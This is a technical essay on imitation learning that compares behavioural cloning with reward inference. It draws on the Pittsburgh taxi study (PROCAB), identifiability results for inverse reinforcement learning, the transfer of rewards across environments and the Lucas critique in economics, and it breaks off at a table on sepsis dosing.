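In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when a learner can overcome its initial ignorance of a hidden context that stays the same throughout a run, like the unlocked door. The history must eventually reveal the context, the learner must be able to recover from mistakes it makes before then, and its policy must be flexible enough to use what the history reveals. Methods that let the policy act during training can then eventually match the demonstrator's average reward, either by asking the demonstrator for corrections, as DAgger does, or by comparing the policy's own runs with the demonstrator's.

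Cloning from recorded histories has no such guarantee. Its bound on the average loss depends on the sum of all the errors, including the early ones, whereas the bound for the methods with practice depends on the errors that remain late in a long run. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss is as large as cloning's bound allows, even if the clone's errors on the demonstrator's histories eventually disappear.

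They also simulated the choice between five options. This time the demonstrator made mistakes at an adjustable rate, and the signal after each choice was sometimes wrong. After 2,000 steps, the learner that treated its own choices as interventions matched the demonstrator at every setting where the signal was at all informative. The clone matched her at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in the setting could determine which happened. When it failed, it repeated its first choice indefinitely, so it was right in only one run in five. Cloning succeeded over a wider range of settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes, as the example of the doors would suggest.

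In another test, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that changed from run to run. The demonstrator received the target, but the learner received only a signal showing whether its speed was above or below the target. Cloning did worse with a five-step history than without one. DAgger's performance did not decline sharply with the history, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it. The results were similar for a four-legged robot that received its target speed only after 200 steps.

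These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, whose clones usually did better with a second observation. A plausible reason is that the policies in the two studies were missing different information. Two successive positions immediately show a robot's current speed, but a policy needs time to find an unknown target speed, and meanwhile the history fills up with its own guesses.

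### When imitation is possible at all

Some hidden information leaves no usable trace in the history. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a policy trained on drone recordings of a motorway. The recordings show the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail lights, which the drivers use to decide when to brake. In a simplified model with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light. The demonstrator always earns a reward of 1, but a clone that takes each action exactly as often as she does in each traffic situation earns 0.5 on average.

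Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove when a learner can be sure of matching the demonstrator in a single decision. Its inputs must account for everything that influenced her choice and also affected the outcome other than through that choice. The learner can ignore anything that influenced her choice but had no other effect on the outcome, or that affected the outcome but played no part in her choice.

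Suppose the commuter sometimes takes another road because of her mood, and her mood has no other effect on the journey. A clone that takes that road at random, as often as she does, will do as well as she does on average. But her son's presence in the car determines both which way she goes and which way is right, so a clone that can't tell whether he is in the car cannot match her.

Other inputs can sometimes make up for a missing one. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner without a microphone. In their example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on all sides can reproduce the driver's reactions exactly. Without the side camera, no policy can do better than chance. They extend the analysis to sequences of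 decisions and show that a learner can sometimes succeed despite an unavoidable early mistake, if a later action prevents the mistake from affecting the outcome.

The condition requires a diagram of which variables influence which others. Drawing one is feasible for a few named quantities, but much harder for a policy that works from raw camera images. The condition also has to guarantee success in every situation that fits the diagram, so even when the condition is not met, the data in a particular set of recordings may still make imitation possible.

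### Do newer policies have the same problems?

Older evidence suggested that giving clones a history makes them worse, but that is no longer a safe general rule. Longer histories helped slightly in the 2026 experiments by Zeng and colleagues, who had plenty of demonstrations. More data may well reduce the confusion in such tasks, but Codevilla and colleagues found that it increased the confusion when the added recordings were mostly similar to the existing ones.

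The two-door calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so it still applies to any clone that predicts the demonstrator's actions from a history that reveals the hidden context only slowly. Researchers are still working on remedies for missing information. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish what only the demonstrator could observe from noise that neither she nor the learner could observe. They use earlier parts of each recording as an *instrument*, a quantity that helps predict the inputs but is unrelated to the noise, so the fit uses only variation in the inputs that the noise did not cause. On simulated control tasks, including some with robots, their method did better than earlier causal methods.

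## Why does a new goal or a changed environment make a cloned policy wrong?

She works out her left turn, even if without much thought, from her goal (the office), the dynamics (how the roads connect and where each turn leads) and her preferences (how much she minds delay, hills or heavy traffic). Her policy is the set of turns she works out this way, one for each junction. Behavioural cloning copies the turns but not the goal, dynamics or preferences behind them. When the bridge closes, she can work out a new turn from the new road layout and her old goal and preferences, but the clone can't because it has none of these.

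### A network of five roads

A small example shows how much this can matter. A driver starts at S and wants to reach G. There are two junctions on the way, L on the left and R on the right, and five one-way roads:

- S to L costs 2, and L to G costs 2.
- S to R costs 3, and R to G costs 3.
- L to R costs 4.

The cost of a road might be its length in minutes plus something for whatever else she dislikes about it. Suppose she prefers cheap routes but doesn't always take the cheapest, and that the probability of a route ζ is

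P(ζ) = exp(−cost(ζ)) / Σ exp(−cost(ζ′))

where the sum runs over all the routes to her destination. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used this formula to model taxi drivers. Routes of equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less probable.

| Route | Cost | Probability, all roads open | Probability, L–G closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
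| S–L–G | 4 | 0.876 | – |
| S–R–G | 6 | 0.118 | 0.953 |
| S–L–R–G | 9 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

With all roads open, she goes left at S with probability 0.88, and a clone with enough recordings learns this number accurately. If the road from L to G then closes, anyone who goes left has to continue through R, at a total cost of 9 instead of 6. The probability of going left should fall to 0.05, but the clone's stays at 0.88. If the clone takes the only open road once it reaches L, it pays 0.88 × 9 + 0.12 × 6 = 8.64 on average. A model that knows the road costs and recomputes pays 6.14. (It doesn't get down to 6 because the formula also copies her occasional expensive choices.)

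A new goal has the same effect. If she wants to go to R instead of G, the direct road costs 3 and the way through L costs 6, so the probability of going left should again be 0.05. If her goal is still G but she comes to dislike the road from S to L, raising its cost from 2 to 5, the probability should be 0.27. The clone goes left with probability 0.88 in all these cases.

The recomputation works backwards from the destination, G. Each junction gets a number, Z, the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from there to G. Z is 1 at G itself and exp(−3) at R. At L, it is exp(−2) for the direct road plus exp(−7) for the way through R, or 0.136 in total. The probability of going left at S is the share of Z at S that comes from routes through L. When L–G closes, Z at L loses the direct road's term and falls to about 0.0009, 150 times smaller, and the probability of going left at S falls too. The closure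 therefore affects a decision made one junction earlier, where the driver can't see the sign.

The clone can't do this because 0.88 is compatible with many different sets of costs. If the road from L to R cost 1 instead of 4, she would go left with probability 0.89 when all the roads were open, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.88 in most logs. But after the closure she would go left half the time instead of one time in twenty. The log contains a little evidence about the road from L to R, because even at a cost of 4 she takes it on about one in 150 of her visits to L. But cloning would use those few drives only to fit the choice at L, not the choice at S.

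### What it costs to add the context to the input

The obvious remedy is to give the policy the missing information as inputs. In the five-road network, one extra input indicating whether L–G is open would be enough, as long as the log included some days when it was closed.

The number of contexts grows very quickly with the size of the network. With 20 roads that may each be open or closed and 10 possible destinations, there are 2²⁰ × 10 contexts, or about 10.5 million. At 250 drives a year, the commuter would need about 42,000 years to record one drive in each. A planner needs only the 20 road costs, plus the map, the destination and a current list of closures.

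The policy needs information about more than the roads at the next junction. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a sensible choice also depends on the context of every later action, such as congestion on the roads that the next road leads to. In the route formula, by contrast, the cost of each road depends only on conditions on that road. When a road becomes congested, its cost goes up and other routes become more probable, but no other road's cost has to change.

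Unlike a table, a neural network doesn't have to treat 10.5 million contexts as unrelated. It might learn from a few examples that a closure on the far side of town seldom affects the next turn. But it still has to learn from recorded turns how a closure on one road affects choices on many others, whereas a route planner can calculate this. Researchers often describe this advantage of planning as a general rule. For example, Monfort (2017) writes in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* that policies based on rewards inferred from demonstrations typically generalise across decision processes far better than directly estimated policies.

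### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on real driving. They gave GPS receivers to 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers with between one month and 40 years of experience, and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in three months. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them.

Taxi drivers are good subjects for this question because their destinations and the conditions they respond to keep changing. When Ziebart and colleagues asked drivers what influenced their routes, accidents, construction and the time of day all scored above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a separate survey, 21 students chose routes for a familiar trip under six conditions, including rush hour and fresh snow, and only six chose the same route every time.

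Their model is called PROCAB, short for Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior. It uses the route formula above, but it has to learn the costs. The cost of a road is a weighted sum of its features, which include its length, type, speed category and number of lanes, and the kind of turn needed to enter it. The full version also has features for the time of day, the day of the week, and accidents, congestion and closures from a traffic service. Training adjusts the weights as follows:

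1. Take a recorded trip and, with the present weights, calculate how often the model would use each road between the same two places.
2. Add up the features of those roads and compare the totals with the driver's.
3. Raise the cost of any feature that the model uses too much and lower the cost of any that it uses too little.
4. Repeat with other trips until the totals agree.

If a driver covered 136.3 miles of interstate and crossed 12 bridges in a month, the trained model should do the same on average for the same trips. More than one model can meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that one circles the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. To settle on one model, they choose the probabilities with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread ones that still match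 the totals. The exponential formula follows from that choice.

In a 2009 follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart and colleagues treat each destination as a separate decision process but assume that the weights are the same in all of them. This assumption lets the model handle new destinations, so observing a trip to the airport helps it predict a trip to the hospital.

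For comparison, they built direct models, called Markov models. Some were tables of recent roads, like Krumm's. Others used counts of past decisions made on the way to the same cell of a grid dividing the map. They trained all the models on 80% of the trips. The remaining trips contained 55,725 decisions at intersections with more than one way to continue. The last column of the table gives the geometric average of the probability each model assigned to the driver's actual choice, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.

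| | Next turn correct | Average probability of actual turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 46.4% | 46% |
| Best direct model, recent roads | 86.2% | 73% |
| Best direct model, destination | 85.8% | 73% |
| PROCAB without traffic or time data | 91.0% | 79% |
| PROCAB with traffic and time data | 93.2% | 82% |

Giving the direct model the destination made it less accurate. Its 85.8% accuracy came from a grid with a single cell covering the whole map, so that version didn't use the destination. Accuracy fell to 73.1% with 10,000 cells and to 59.3% with 4 million. Smaller cells describe the goal more exactly, but they leave few or no earlier trips to the same cell for the table to count. Ziebart and colleagues note that extra information could never hurt with unlimited data. PROCAB used the exact destination without this problem, because the destination only determines which routes the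 model has to compare.

The models also predicted whole routes between a known start and destination. For this task, a search supplemented the direct model by finding the most probable route between the two places.

| | Share of distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best direct model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| PROCAB | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The gap is wider for whole routes than for single turns, partly because one wrong turn can put much of a route in the wrong place. If errors were independent, a model that got 86.2% of turns right would get ten in a row right 23% of the time, and one that got 93.2% right would do so 49% of the time.

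PROCAB also estimated where a taxi was going. For each possible destination, it calculated how probable the route so far would be for a driver heading there, then combined this with how common the destination was. After a tenth of the trip, its estimate was off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 9.3 km for the best direct model. After nine tenths, the errors were 3.3 and 6.4 km. Predestination, a rival program that assumes drivers take efficient routes, did about as well as PROCAB later in the trip. PROCAB used one set of learned costs to predict turns, routes and destinations, whereas the table of turns could not be reused in this way.

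### How much the taxi study shows

The full version of PROCAB also had traffic reports and the time, which the direct models lacked, so the study compared more than the learning methods. But PROCAB kept most of its advantage in predicting the next turn without that information. It still got 91.0% right, which preserved 4.8 of its 7 points of advantage.

The 2008 paper reports whole-route results only for the full version of PROCAB. The 2009 follow-up gives figures for an earlier version without traffic or time data, which matched 78.8% of the distance. In the same comparison, three versions of other methods that learn rewards matched between 75.3% and 77.7%, and the fastest route matched 72.4%, almost the same as in the later test. All of these are far above the direct model's 62.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the details of PROCAB.

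The fastest-route planner assumed that drivers minimise travel time and learned nothing from the recordings, yet it closed about half of the gap between the direct model and PROCAB. The map and the ability to plan therefore contributed about as much to PROCAB's advantage as the drivers' preferences did.

A bigger weakness is that the direct models were tables of counts, so they couldn't apply what they learned at one intersection to another. PROCAB could learn from the whole city that drivers avoid small, slow roads. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the direct models' results to the shortage of matching examples. A neural network with the destination, the map and the road features as inputs could also have generalised across intersections. It would still have had to learn the effects of distant roads, but it might have closed much of the gap with PROCAB, and the study didn't include one.

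PROCAB also had many more weights than the 20 costs in the comparison with 10.5 million contexts. Besides the weights on shared features, each road segment had its own weight to account for anything the map didn't describe. With so many weights, the model could have fitted the recorded trips too closely, so training included a penalty on large weights. The number of weights still grows with the number of roads rather than the number of combinations of closures.

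The test used held-out trips by the same drivers in the same city and the same three months. Many of these trips must have connected pairs of places that no training trip had connected, so they test new goals to some extent. But the study didn't include an experiment, such as closing a bridge, to compare how well the models predict detours. Traffic and time data raised PROCAB's accuracy by 2.2 points over all decisions, but Ziebart and colleagues don't separately report its accuracy on trips affected by closures. The study is therefore good evidence that learned costs generalise better than counts across ordinary variation in destinations, but only indirect evidence about sudden changes.

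Roads also suit this approach unusually well, because there is an accurate map and each trip has a clear destination. In the 2009 follow-up, Ziebart and colleagues tested it on the daily activities of 12,248 people from an American survey, where neither is available. They measured accuracy by the number of bits needed to describe one person's day, given the model's predictions. This took 118.3 bits with their model and 122.6 with a simple Markov model, a difference of less than 4%, even though their model also used each person's age and gender and the time of day. They call these experiments preliminary.

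### The same argument in economics

Economists met this problem decades earlier, when they tried to forecast the effects of new taxes and other policies from past data. Much of the early work came from the Cowles Commission, a research group that Jacob Marschak directed in the 1940s. Heckman (1999) writes in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that one of the field's main achievements was to clarify what a forecaster needs to know to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

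Marschak discussed this in his 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, using the example of a monopolist whose product the government may tax. Suppose the firm can sell q units at a price of 20 − q each, that each unit costs 4 to make, and that the tax is t per unit. Its profit is q(16 − t − q), which is highest at

q = 8 − t/2

What a forecaster has to know depends on how the tax behaves:

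- If there has never been a tax and there won't be one, the records show an output of 8, and the forecast is 8. The forecaster doesn't need any theory.
- If the tax has often varied, the forecaster can fit a line to past taxes and outputs. The line gives an output of 6.5 for a tax of 3, again without any information about demand or costs.
- If the government is about to introduce the tax for the first time, the records contain only the number 8. To predict the new output, the forecaster needs to know the demand and the production cost, and has to work out what a profitable firm would do.

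Economists call this underlying information *structural*. A clone following the commuter's ordinary route is like the forecaster with no tax to consider. A clone trained on trips to many destinations, with the destination as an input, is like the forecaster who has seen the tax vary, and the closed bridge is like the new tax.

Marschak also argued that the knowledge one needs depends on the decision one has to make, so a forecaster rarely needs the whole structure. In the road network, for example, a forecaster can predict the driver's choice at S after L–G closes by knowing only that going left costs 3 more than going right. The cost of the road from R to G doesn't matter, since every remaining route uses it.

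In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used in the 1970s on the same grounds. He argued that the equations in these models describe the decision rules of consumers and firms. People choose these rules to suit the conditions they expect, including government policy. A new policy therefore changes the rules, and a model that keeps the old ones gives the wrong forecast, however well it fitted the past.

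One of his examples concerns consumers who spend a fixed fraction k of what they take to be their long-run income. They estimate this income from past earnings, and give recent years more weight. Someone who fits an equation to their spending will find a stable relation between spending and the incomes of the last several years. Now suppose the government announces a permanent payment of x a year. The consumers know it is permanent, so their spending rises by kx at once. The fitted equation treats the payment as a possibly temporary rise in earnings, and in the n-th year it predicts an increase of only

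kx(1 − βλⁿ)

β is the weight consumers give to next year's income relative to this year's, and λ determines how slowly they revise their estimates. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.7, the equation predicts about a third of the true increase in the first year and 84% in the fifth. The forecast eventually becomes correct in this case, but Lucas shows that the error may persist if the payment keeps growing.

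The error can also be large. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that buy machines, which the economists Hall and Jorgenson had analysed on the assumption that firms regard it as permanent. Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10, with interest at 14% a year and wear at 15%. A permanent credit lowers the cost of using the machine for a year by only 2.90, because next year's buyers also get the credit, which reduces the machine's resale value. If the credit instead lasts one year at a time, with an average gap of five years, a firm that buys while it is available owns a machine that will probably be worth its normal price a year later. A year's use then costs 13.10 less than in a year without the credit, so the effect on investment is about 4.5 times as large. Lucas thinks more realistic delays would reduce this figure somewhat. If the credit comes and goes even more often, the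 ratio is about 7.

Lucas accepted that these models forecast well in the short run, and he expected them to improve, but he argued that this success is no evidence that they can predict the effects of a new economic policy. Someone who judges a clone by its accuracy on held-back recordings similarly risks taking that accuracy as evidence that it will work in changed conditions. One difference is that an economic model keeps predicting the old behaviour after people have changed theirs, whereas a cloned policy that drives a car carries out the old behaviour itself.

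A structural model helps only if its structure is right, and economists have found this hard to achieve. Heckman describes the record of the structural approach as "at best, mixed" and says that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters. Models that use less theory and stick more closely to the data have often described it better. Economists also still use models that Lucas's argument may undermine. *Fiscal policies in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, for example, simulates policies with a model that it acknowledges may be subject to his criticism. The paper also describes alternative models based on "deep parameters", such as preferences and technology, which are supposed to stay the same when policy changes.

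### When the old policy is good enough

A cloned policy lacks the information it needs to recompute its choices, but this only matters if the new answer differs from the old one. If roadworks raise the cost of the road from L to G from 2 to 2.5, the driver should go left with probability 0.82, but the clone still goes left with probability 0.88. The clone does slightly better, with an average cost of 4.70 compared with 4.81 for the model that recomputes, because left is still the lowest-cost choice and the clone makes it more often. Left remains the lowest-cost choice until the cost of the road from L to G reaches 4, twice its usual value.

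The clone also doesn't need to recompute in contexts that the recordings cover well. The 10.5 million contexts include every combination of closures, but most combinations almost never happen. If each of the 20 roads is closed on 1% of days, independently of the others, then 98% of days have at most one closure. That leaves 21 road conditions and 10 destinations, or 210 contexts. A particular closure and destination would still occur together on only about one trip in 1,200, so a single commuter's log would contain few examples, but a fleet of taxis could record them all. A later section discusses policies trained on such varied recordings, with the goal or a written instruction as an input.

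Many actions are also right whatever the goal. A driver should stay in her lane and brake for pedestrians whether she is going to the office or the hospital, which is why ALVINN's networks could steer while a separate program chose the turns. Even at intersections, the destination often makes no difference. The direct model that ignored it still predicted 85.8% of the taxi drivers' turns, perhaps because so many drivers stayed on the main road. Including such decisions in an average can hide a policy's failures on the others. Ziebart and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 95% of the recorded "decisions" had only one option, so even a policy that was wrong at every real choice would have scored 95%.

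If the task is to predict a person, the clone may be right where the planner is wrong. On the first morning of the closure, the commuter may not have heard about it. She will then turn left as usual, as the clone predicts, while a planner with up-to-date traffic information will predict the ring road. Lucas similarly argues that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a change in government policy only if they can be fairly confident that people understand the change as they do. When a policy changes without explanation, he expects the response to be unpredictable, even for someone with the right structural model.

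A planner also depends on its map and its costs. If its map doesn't show that the bridge is closed, it will recommend the left turn too. The recomputing model in the five-road example was given the correct costs, but PROCAB had to infer them from what drivers did. Such inferences can contain errors that show up only when conditions change.

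## What transfers better than a cloned policy, and on what conditions?

PROCAB could predict trips to new destinations because it had learned what drivers avoid, whereas the tables had learned only which way drivers turn. Ng and Russell had argued more generally in 2000 that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. Chen and colleagues add that the reward should be defined over abstract features of states and actions. A penalty for each minute on the road, for example, applies in any town, unlike a reward for being on Mill Road.

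How well a planner does with a reward inferred from demonstrations depends on how precisely the demonstrations determine that reward. Often many different rewards fit the demonstrations, and a planner using the wrong one can do worse than a cloned policy.

### Matching feature totals and planning again

Abbeel and Ng published a widely used procedure in 2004, which Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse reinforcement learning in contextual MDPs*, summarise. Like PROCAB, it treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features and adjusts the weights until the feature totals match the demonstrator's, but it does this by building up a mixture of policies:

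1. Start with any policy and calculate its average feature totals, usually counting later steps for less.
2. Subtract the policy's totals from the demonstrator's, and use the differences as reward weights.
3. Plan the best policy for those weights, and mix its totals with those of the earlier policies.
4. Repeat from step 2, using the mixed totals, until they are close to the demonstrator's.

Suppose the commuter's drives average 20 minutes and one hill, and the first policy's drives average 26 minutes and no hills. Subtracting the policy's averages from the commuter's gives −6 for minutes and +1 for hills, so the next reward takes off 6 points per minute and adds 1 per hill. The planner then looks for a quicker route.

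Once the totals match, the mixture of policies earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, because the reward depends only on the totals. Matching the totals is therefore enough for imitation in the same town. In a new town, the program has to plan with the weights it inferred, which may be wrong. The commuter may hate hills but put up with this one because the quick route goes over it. If the program inferred a weight of +1 per hill, it would choose the hillier of two equally quick routes elsewhere.

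Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which the procedure matches the demonstrator with a mixture that follows one policy 80% of the time and each of two very different policies 10% of the time. They note that such switching between extremes often imitates the demonstrator poorly in practice.

PROCAB's path-probability formula avoids such mixtures but has trouble with loops. In a small example network from Chen and colleagues, each extra lap of a loop doubles the number of possible routes, so the formula's sum over routes is finite only if a lap's cost is more than ln 2 (about 0.69). A loop can therefore restrict the costs the program can learn, even if no demonstrator used it.

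### What reward inference needs and cloning does not

Behavioural cloning needs only recorded situations and actions. Inferring a reward and planning with it takes a good deal more:

- **Features.** Someone has to choose quantities that capture what the demonstrator cares about, or a network has to learn them. If hills matter to her and the features leave them out, no choice of weights will be right.
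- **Dynamics.** The program needs a model or simulator of the training environment to calculate what each candidate reward would lead to, and another of the new environment to plan there. Belogolovsky and colleagues treat learning the dynamics as a separate problem to solve first.
- **Planning.** Every adjustment of the weights requires a new plan, and so does every new environment.
- **A theory of the demonstrator.** The program has to assume how reliably she chooses what is best for her. If it takes her for more careful than she is, it will read her slips as preferences.

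Belogolovsky and colleagues describe a way to reduce planning when the reward changes but the dynamics do not. The feature totals of earlier policies remain valid, so a program can quickly calculate how much reward each would collect under the new reward weights. In each state, it takes the action that looks best according to any of those policies. In their simulations, this did about as well as planning from scratch.

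### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Excluding it by hand doesn't help much. Chen and colleagues point out that when the demonstrations are noisy, such degenerate rewards may be the only ones under which the recorded behaviour is strictly optimal. This is one reason researchers usually model the demonstrator as preferring better actions without always taking the best one.

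Even then, many different rewards remain consistent with the demonstrations. In the five-road network, the road from S to L cost 2, and the roads from L to G and from L to R cost 2 and 4. Suppose a program learned 3, 1 and 3 instead, adding 1 to the cost of reaching L and subtracting 1 from the cost of leaving it. Every route from S to G would have the same total cost as before, so no number of recorded drives could reveal the mistake.

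This mistake is harmless when L–G closes, because the remaining routes still have the right total costs. But suppose the council builds a second street from S to L, with a cost of 2.5 based on its length and surface. The driver would take the old street with probability 0.62, because its cost to her is 2. The program would take it with probability 0.38, because it estimates that cost as 3.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They assume a demonstrator who values some randomness as well as reward, so she takes every action with some probability. If π(a | s) is her policy, then for any function v of the state, the reward

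r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P gives their probabilities, λ is the weight on randomness, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy determines only 80 of them, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and the other 20 are the free values of v.

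In this formula, v(s) is the total reward the demonstrator expects from state s onwards. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The commuter may turn left because she enjoys the river on Mill Road or because Mill Road leads to the office, and her log fits both explanations. Cao and colleagues cite Lucas's criticism of economic models to explain why this matters. A reward that reproduces the old behaviour is no better than a clone if it predicts the wrong behaviour once conditions change.

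### Two rooms and two buttons

An example adapted from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much damage a wrong reward can do. A woman is in room A or room B. Every minute she presses one of two buttons, and then a machine moves her. She earns a reward of 1 for each minute in B and nothing in A.

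In the training environment, the machine puts her in A 75% of the time whichever button she presses, so she presses them at random. The opposite reward, −1 for each minute in B, also predicts random presses, so it fits her behaviour perfectly.

Someone then rewires the machine so that, in A, the first button leaves her where she is and the second takes her to B permanently. She would press the second button with probability 0.79, while a planner with the opposite reward presses it with probability 0.04. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting the value she places on randomness, the average score falls by about 4.81, from 16.2 to 11.4.

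A clone would keep pressing the buttons at random and soon end up in B, losing only about 0.18. In this example, the clone is a much safer choice.

### How different the training environments must be

A second environment can answer the question if it changes where the actions lead. If the commuter also lived in a town where the road by the river led away from her office, her choices there would show whether she liked the river. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two demonstrators who have the same reward but act under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant added at every step. Observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors is also enough. It also helps to restrict the possible rewards, for example by assuming that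 the reward depends on the state and not on the action.

These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite log, two environments can pass the test in theory and still be too alike to tell rewards apart in practice. In the second training environment of the two-room example, the woman usually lands in B, and pressing the first button in A makes her slightly more likely to stay in A. If it raises that chance by one percentage point, she presses it 49.8% of the time when she is in A, compared with 50.2% under the opposite reward. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 50,000 recorded presses in A.

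Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In one environment, many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, and they form a flat set, like a plane in a high-dimensional space. A second environment gives another plane, and the true reward lies where the two cross. Small errors in the planes move the crossing point only a little if they cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel.

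Let θ be this angle, strictly the second of a series of angles between the two sets, and let ε be how far the demonstrators fall short of the best possible score under the learned reward. A planner that uses this reward under any new dynamics then loses at most

ε / (C · sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. At 90 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 0.5. At 2 degrees it is about 0.0003, so the guarantee is some 1,600 times weaker. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that C can make the bound very loose even at a good angle, and that the result covers the worst case.

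They also prove a weaker result, that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original ones. This may be enough for a slightly heavier car, but it would not justify using the reward with a completely different road network.

In one set of experiments, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with wind blowing from one of two directions. The program learned a reward from both sets of demonstrations, and was then tested with a third wind direction or with controls that moved it in the wrong directions. The learned reward transferred better when the training wind was strong, because strong wind made the two training environments differ more.

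### Rewards from one environment also fail

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared cloning with several other methods in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 environments with new dynamics. The demonstrations came from either one training environment or ten.

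The single-environment methods included GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which learns a reward by training a program to distinguish a policy's runs from the demonstrations. Another method, RIME, imitates demonstrators under several dynamics to train one robust policy, which it uses in new environments without planning again. The table gives the worst loss over the 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, a reward learned in any one training environment transferred about equally badly to the others. In the "uneven" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

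| | Demonstrations from | Even set | Uneven set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inferred reward | Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward | Environments chosen by the program | 2.86 | 12.63 |

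Learning a reward can therefore also overfit to the setting of the demonstrations. Given a single environment, both ways of learning a reward did worse than the clone, even though the program planned afresh for every new environment with full knowledge of its dynamics. The two-room example suggests that this happens because a planner pursues the wrong parts of its reward wherever the new dynamics allow, while the clone repeats behaviour that was at least sensible where it was demonstrated.

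In the even sets, inferred rewards did much better than cloning when the demonstrations came from several environments. But RIME did almost as well there with one fixed policy, so varied demonstrations could give about five sixths of that improvement without planning again. In the uneven sets, which were harder, RIME did worse than the clone, and taking the environments in turn barely improved on the clone. The large gain there came from choosing where to ask for demonstrations.

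To make that choice, the program estimates how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter elsewhere, then requests the next demonstration in the most informative one. Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase in which the program tries every environment, the loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. If acting well in an environment outside the set depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, some loss may remain there however many demonstrations the program collects.

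In a second test, the program chose which of 100 random mazes, each with up to three goals, to see demonstrated. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well on those mazes as it did with 100 demonstrations when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the ordinary squares.

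All of these worlds are tiny, and the simulated demonstrators chose their actions exactly as the reward learner assumed. The learner also gave each state-action pair its own weight. Abstract features shared between states would have determined more of the reward, which is why a single city was enough for PROCAB to be useful. The study didn't include an ordinary clone trained on all ten environments with a description of the dynamics as an extra input.

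### Doctors and patients

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested that last kind of clone, but with patients instead of environments. In their *contextual inverse reinforcement learning*, fixed facts about each case, such as a patient's age and weight, determine how much each part of the reward counts. They illustrate the idea with a driving simulator in which the rewards for an ambulance and a bus both depend on speed, collisions and leaving the road. Speed counts more for the ambulance, which may also drive off the road. The program learns how the reward depends on the kind of vehicle, so it can plan for a kind that wasn't in its training data.

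Their main application is sepsis, a life-threatening infection. They first built a simulator from hospital records, with a known reward that varied from patient to patient. The clone received the patient's details, the current measurements and a summary of the dynamics. It matched the demonstrator almost perfectly on the patients in its training data but did poorly on new ones until it had many demonstrations. The reward learner did well on new patients with far fewer. It also earned almost as much reward as the demonstrator while often choosing different actions, so the share of matching actions was a poor measure of treatment quality.

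Belogolovsky and colleagues explain that the reward changes gradually with the context, but the best action can change suddenly. Similarly, the lowest-cost route in the five-road network changes only when a road's cost passes a certain point. A planner can calculate that point from the smoothly changing costs, whereas a clone has to learn it from examples.

They then used the records of real doctors. The programs had to predict which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug a doctor gave in each four-hour period. They kept the data from a fifth of the 14,591 patients for testing.

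| | Doses predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
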